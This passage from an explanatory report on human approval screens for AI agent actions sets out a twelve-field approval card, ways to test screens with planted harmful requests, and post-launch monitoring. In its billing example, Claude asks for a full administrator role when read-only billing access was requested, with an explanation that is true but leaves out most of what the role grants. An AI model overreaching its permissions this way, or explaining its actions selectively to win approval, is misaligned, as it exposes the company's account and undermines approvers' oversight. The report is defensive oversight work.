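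A wrong statement could do more harm than a missing one, since people may trust a confident summary and stop looking. Hossain and colleagues therefore link each statement to the steps behind it, which the person can open. They haven't yet tested whether people catch a wrong summary. Their organized screen did no better than a log for violations that pass through several files, and they suggest that a short chain such as "invoices → copied rows → report.csv → auditor" might help.

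### A complete card for the billing request

Anthropic reports an internal incident that is a good example for the card. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control at the root, or top level, of the company's cloud account. The classifier detected the mismatch before the action ran.

Anthropic gives few other details, so the names, times and earlier steps in this example are invented. J. Moreau has asked the agent to give access to R. Haddad, who works in finance.

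| Field | What the card shows | What it tells the approver |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Effect | Grant a role | Somebody will gain new powers |
| 2. Targets | To: R. Haddad, finance, account confirmed in the company directory. On: main cloud account, ID 2207-5518 | The right person is receiving the role |
| 3. Scope and duration | Full administrator of the whole account; no end date | Haddad could change or delete anything, indefinitely |
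| 4. Data leaving | None now; the role allows its holder to copy all stored data | The risk comes after the approval |
| 5. Can it be undone? | You can remove the role; changes and copies made with it may remain | Removing it tomorrow may be too late |
| 6. Your instruction | "Please give Rana read-only access to billing." J. Moreau, 14:02 | The request covered reading, and only billing |
| 7. Agent and trigger | Claude, for J. Moreau. It has read no outside material since the instruction | There is no sign of planted instructions, but the role is still wrong |
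| 8. Origin and combined effect | Role chosen from the provider's list at 14:05. At 14:04 the agent enabled remote sign-in for Haddad | Haddad could control the account from anywhere |
| 9. New or changed | First administrator role for Haddad, and the first this agent has requested | This is not a routine request |
| 10. Not inspected | Linked accounts at other companies | The role may reach further than the card shows |
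| 11. Expiry | 14:20; without an answer, nothing happens. Digest under "Details" | There is no need to hurry |
| 12. Agent's explanation, unverified | "This role provides the billing access that Rana needs." | It is true, but it leaves out everything else the role provides |

The third and sixth rows are enough to decide this request. The role allows everything, but the instruction allowed only reading billing data. The screen should show these two rows next to each other, whatever their numbers in the standard, because the approver has to compare them.

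The agent's explanation is true, since a full administrator can read the bills. Requiring agents to describe their actions truthfully would not have helped, nor would software that looked for false statements.

The approver also needs a useful alternative to refusal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* proposes a "Modify" button beside Approve and Reject. Here the button could offer "Billing, read only", if the cloud provider has such a role. Changing the role creates a different action, so the system has to show a new card and compute a new digest before anyone approves it.

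The real incident shows that the mismatch was visible from the request and the role, and that an agent can ask for far too much even when no attacker is involved. It doesn't show that a person reading this card would have caught the problem, because a classifier made the comparison. Anthropic also chose the case as an example of success.

### The same card for a payment

A payment uses the same twelve fields, but six of them change:

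- **Effect:** "Pay".
- **Target:** the account holder's name, the full account number and the result of the bank's name check.
- **Amount and duration:** €48,200, once.
- **Content:** the payment reference and the invoice.
- **Can it be undone?** "Not reliably, once the bank has sent it."
- **New or changed:** "The supplier's account number changed two days ago."

When an agent starts a payment, the card must meet the requirements for an ordinary payment and also show, in the eighth field, whether the account number came from the company's supplier record or from an email the agent read.

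The best arrangement is a common order of fields, with contents that depend on the type of action. RAR already works similarly, since the type of a request determines which details accompany it. Using one identical layout for every action would be easy to learn, but many rows would be empty or oddly worded. A separate design for each action would fit better, but people would have to search for the amount or the recipient each time.

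A familiar layout could also encourage people to approve without reading. Cards for irreversible actions should look different from routine ones, for example by asking the approver to select the correct recipient or amount before the Approve button works. This step would slow down every honest request, so few actions should require it.

### When only five fields fit

Twelve fields are a lot to read. In a study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers rated the workload of the fullest screen at 43 on a scale of 100, compared with 27 for the plainest. The card in the billing example is even longer than that fullest screen.

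Each field should justify the time it takes to read, just as each prompt should. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and causes a loss of €50,000, and the reviewer's wage is €60 an hour, a field that takes three seconds to read costs €0.05 per action. To break even, it has to raise the share of harmful requests stopped by one percentage point, which a useful field could easily do. But each added field may also make people less likely to read the others. The calculation leaves out this effect, which nobody has measured for these fields.

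If only five fit on a phone, the card should keep these:

1. The effect, in a fixed verb.
2. Every target, with its verification status.
3. The amount or scope, and the duration.
4. The user's instruction, verbatim.
5. The origin of the data and the combined effect with earlier steps.

The first three fields describe the action, the fourth gives the approver something to compare it with, and the fifth adds information that a description of the action alone would lack. Together they would reveal the blind copy, the administrator role and the auditor's spreadsheet. For the invoice with changed bank details, the verification status can read "new account, not confirmed".

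The agent's explanation should be removed first, because the other fields should already contain everything in it that matters. The exact content and the information about undoing the action would move to a second screen, and the first screen should show a warning when either is alarming. Gaps in inspection don't need a separate row if the card marks the affected field "not checked". The digest still works when nobody sees it.

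A company without reliable logs of its agents' earlier steps can't fill in the fifth field. It should show the exact content instead, and block those agents from sending files outside the company when a user has restricted what may leave.

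## Testing an approval screen

A company that adopts the twelve fields has to test the screen it builds from them. Three checks cover most of what can go wrong:

1. Two different actions must never produce the same screen.
2. Changing any detail after approval must make the approval invalid.
3. People must refuse harmful requests that a tester has planted among ordinary ones.

The first two tests need only software, so it makes sense to finish them before involving people. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator on people who check AI decisions, recommends a written test plan with the sample size and the error rates the company will tolerate. Setting those numbers beforehand makes it harder for the company to explain away a bad result.

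### Two checks for software

For the first check, a tester takes an ordinary request for each tool, changes one detail at a time and compares the two approval screens. The payments of 10 and 10,000 that produced identical requests would have failed this check. Other changes worth trying are a different currency, a lookalike letter from another alphabet, an extra recipient at the end of a long list, and new words at the end of a long message. The tester should compare screenshots at phone size, because a phone may cut off the part that changed.

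The tester has to cover the action digest before comparing the cards for two different actions. The digests always differ, so cards that print them will pass the test even if everything a person can read is the same.

For the second check, the tester approves a request, alters one field and tries to run it. The system should reject the altered request. The tester repeats this for every field and every place where people can approve, then tries using an approval twice, after it has expired, and in another session. None of this depends on human judgment, so no failure is acceptable. The checks should run again whenever developers change the software.

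### Planting harmful requests

In one study, Anthropic swapped one prompt for a dangerous command. The study is a good model for testing an approval screen because the testers didn't know what it measured and nothing dangerous could run.

A company can improve its test by choosing at random when the harmful request appears. If half the people see it among their first ten requests and the other half after their fiftieth, a difference between the groups probably comes from the timing.

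Submitting a complete test action is better than changing the words on the prompt. Changing the words is safe, but it bypasses the software that normally draws the screen. If the tester submits a payment to a dummy account, that software draws the approval screen as usual, and the component that executes payments discards the approval. Someone must confirm before the test that the component will discard it.

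The planted requests should cover several failures, such as a changed account number, a hidden recipient and an excessive role. Some of the harmless requests should look unusual, because otherwise the test won't reveal whether the screen makes people refuse anything out of the ordinary. Kodathala and colleagues included 11 harmless "near misses" in their tests, among them a large payment the user had asked for, two recipients the user had named, and a message with an urgent tone.

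Testers can also ask people what they expect an action to do and how sure they are. Hossain and colleagues scored people's confidence with the Brier score, the average of

(f − o)²

where f is the stated probability of being right and o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and someone who always says "50 percent" scores 0.25. The score was 0.210 on the plainest screen and 0.143 on the fullest. Confident mistakes deserve attention because an approver who feels sure won't ask a colleague.

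### Planting requests on working staff

Planting test requests in the real queue can show how staff behave on a busy Friday, which a trial with volunteers in a copy of the system can't. However, it means deceiving colleagues. Many companies already do something similar with phishing simulations, which are fake scam emails sent to their own staff, but the published guidance on these simulations is contradictory.

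Some official bodies favor surprise tests. NIST's catalogue of security controls, quoted in Fiehler's *NIST and No-Notice*, includes "no-notice" social engineering attempts among its practical exercises. The ICO suggests checking that reviews are meaningful through "mystery shopping", in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information.

Airports test screeners during live work with threat image projection, which adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag or shows the X-ray of an invented bag. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), in the version the UK applied in January 2023, bars any hint beforehand and requires a message after the screener responds or misses the threat. The equipment must be able to store each screener's results for at least 12 months, and only authorised people may control it.

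If a test request asks for payment to a real supplier's supposedly new bank account, a careful approver will phone the supplier, who will be alarmed to hear about it. The request should therefore name an invented supplier whose phone number reaches the testers.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre is wary of phishing simulations. Its *Phishing attacks* warns that punishing people who click on a fake email starts to resemble entrapment, and advises companies to consult their HR department first. It adds that employees who fear for their jobs won't report mistakes.

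Google's *On Fire Drills and Phishing Tests* (2024) describes how phishing tests leave employees feeling tricked and swamp security teams with thousands of needless reports. Google has to run these tests under FedRAMP, the US government's security program for cloud services, but would rather send an email that is labeled as a drill and asks people to report it. A labeled drill would let approvers practice refusing and reporting requests, but it can't measure whether they would notice a fraudulent one.

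Much of the evidence against simulations concerns their use as training. Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 healthcare employees over eight months and concluded that the training offered limited value (*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*). Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues analyzed 17 campaigns at a university, where anyone who clicked saw a short lesson (*Breaking Bad Email Habits*, 2026). The click rate the next time was 20 percent among those who had clicked and 9 percent among those who hadn't.

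Most of that gap reflects lasting differences between people. Hydari and colleagues attribute between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points of it to the earlier click and its lesson. People who engaged with the lesson were still more likely to click again than those who dismissed it, perhaps because they had learned that a mistake has no consequences.

These findings are a good reason not to expect planted requests to train anyone. They don't weaken the case for using planted requests to compare two screens, where the remedy for a bad result is a better screen. A company that plants requests on its staff should follow a few rules:

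- Tell staff that it sometimes plants requests, but not when.
- Tell the approver straight after the decision, and explain how to report a real one.
- Store results under random codes instead of names, and never use them for discipline.
- Warn the security team, so that it doesn't investigate a test as an attack.
- Leave all other defences on. According to Google, some phishing tests require companies to bypass them, and attackers could exploit an exception that somebody forgets to remove.

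Planted requests may also make approvers more alert. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to search for a rare letter among similar ones. Adding 50 planted letters, with feedback, to 250 ordinary searches helped students find more of the rare letters in the ordinary searches without causing more false alarms. But detection improved mainly for targets that resembled the planted ones, so planting fake invoices may not help approvers notice a request for an excessive administrator role.

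One search in six was planted, a far higher rate than a finance department would tolerate. The effect also complicates measurement, because approvers will probably do better in a month with many planted requests than in a month without any.

### Why one rate is not enough

Hossain and colleagues report both the unsafe approval rate and the legitimate approval rate, because an approver who refuses everything scores zero on both and stops all work. A screen covered in red warnings could make people refuse more requests, including legitimate ones, and it would look like an improvement if only the unsafe approval rate were reported.

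Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, can't replace separate approval rates for harmful and legitimate requests, because it depends on how common harmful requests are. Half of the requests in the study were harmful, and the fullest screen scored best, with 80.8 percent against 68.3 percent for the plainest. If only 10 requests in 10,000 were harmful, the same approval rates would give the fullest screen 86 percent and the plainest 92 percent, while someone who approved everything without looking would score 99.9 percent.

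### When harmful requests are rare

The two rates become more useful when a company converts them into numbers of requests. With 10 harmful requests among 10,000,

harmful requests stopped = 10 × (1 − unsafe approval rate)

harmless requests refused = 9,990 × (1 − legitimate approval rate)

The first two columns below use the rates and median times from the study. The third assumes that a company shows the fullest screen only for the riskiest 500 requests, and that those 500 include eight of the ten harmful requests.

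| Per 10,000 requests | Plainest screen | Fullest screen | Fullest for the riskiest 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped | 4.5 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| Harmless requests refused | 830 | 1,415 | 860 |
| Reading time | 45 hours | 92 hours | 48 hours |

Using the fullest screen everywhere stops about three more harmful requests, but it adds 47 hours of reading and about 580 mistaken refusals. On either screen, only about one refusal in 190 concerns a harmful request, so a security team that investigates every refusal will mostly find honest colleagues.

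Let L be the average loss from a harmful request, r the cost of a mistaken refusal and w the hourly cost of an approver's time. The fullest screen is worth using everywhere if

3.1 × L > 580 × r + 47 × w

At €60 an hour and €10 per mistaken refusal, which might mean someone has to resend an email, L has to exceed about €2,800. If a mistaken refusal costs €100, because a delivery waits or an engineer sits idle, the threshold rises to almost €20,000. Showing the fullest screen only for the riskiest 500 requests lowers it to about €1,200. The 500 and the eight are invented, but a company that can sort its requests by risk, even roughly, should gain something from doing so.

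The numbers taken from the study are also uncertain. The estimate of 580 extra refusals is based on a difference of seven decisions (17 refusals out of 120, compared with 10), so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to more than twice that.

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50 percent to 1 percent. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, approvers will probably stop fewer harmful requests than the table suggests. They may also refuse fewer harmless ones, since they have less reason to be suspicious.

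### How many decisions a test needs

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new screen really lowers the unsafe approval rate from 32.5 to 24.2 percent, the difference between the complete log and the organized screen. The usual standard is 80 percent power at the 5 percent level. This means that the test will detect a real difference of that size four times out of five, and will report a difference that doesn't exist one time in 20. The number of decisions on harmful requests needed for each screen is

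n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. With 0.325 and 0.242, n comes to about 460. Hossain and colleagues had 120.

The formula assumes independent decisions, so a test in which each person makes several needs more of them. If each person judges m harmful requests, and ρ measures how alike their decisions are, from 0 to 1, the number of people needed is

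n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

If each person sees six harmful requests and ρ is 0.2, an invented but plausible value, each screen needs about 153 people, who make 920 decisions in total. Each extra request per person reduces the number of people needed by less than the one before, and even with hundreds of requests each, the company would need at least 92 people per screen.

The test would also have to keep harmful requests fairly rare. If one request in 50 is harmful, each person would have to review 300 requests to see six harmful ones, which takes almost three hours at 33 seconds per request. Few companies can spare 153 approvers for that long.

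A small test can still find a large fault. Distinguishing a rate of 55 percent from one of 24.2 percent takes only about 36 independent decisions per screen, so a company with a dozen approvers can find out whether its screen is very bad. Finer comparisons are better left to researchers. Even if approvers refuse all 20 planted requests, the unsafe approval rate could be as high as 14 percent.

### Monitoring after launch

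A test covers one version of the screen for a few hours. After launch, the system can record five measures continuously, each with a large blind spot:

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | A sudden change, or a team that never refuses | Whether people are careless or the requests harmless |
| Decision time | Approvals too quick for anyone to have read the card | Whether a slow approver was reading or having lunch |
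| Refusals by field | Which facts make people refuse | Which facts reassured those who approved |
| Share of standing grants | People trying to escape the prompts | Whether the grants are narrow or dangerous |
| Confirmed bad approvals | Real failures, and what the screen showed | Harm that nobody has discovered |

The first two measures work better together. If a team approves nearly everything and spends two seconds on a twelve-field card, nobody is reading the card. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the UK regulator's advice to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they assessed its output. Under European data protection law, their decisions may count as fully automated.

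Testers can count refusals by field only if the screen records a reason for each refusal, ideally through one tap on the field that looked wrong. A field that never leads to a refusal is a candidate for removal, unless it guards against something rare and very harmful.

Standing grants can spread quickly. According to Anthropic, the share of Claude Code users who had written a rule letting some commands run without asking was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks in June 2026. Zhong and colleagues argue that frequent, uninformative prompts drive people to choose "always allow". A rising share is therefore a reason to check the prompts before blaming the users.

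Confirmed bad approvals are the most important measure and the hardest to interpret. At the rates in the table above, the fullest screen would let through between two and three harmful requests in 10,000, so a rise from two to four could easily be chance. Many bad approvals will also go unreported. A company can look for them by adapting a step from Yan's study, which showed participants the actions that had gone ahead and asked whether each was "Fine with it," "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". Asking this about a random sample of last week's approvals would catch some mistakes while people can still undo them, but it would miss any where the approver still believes the false story.
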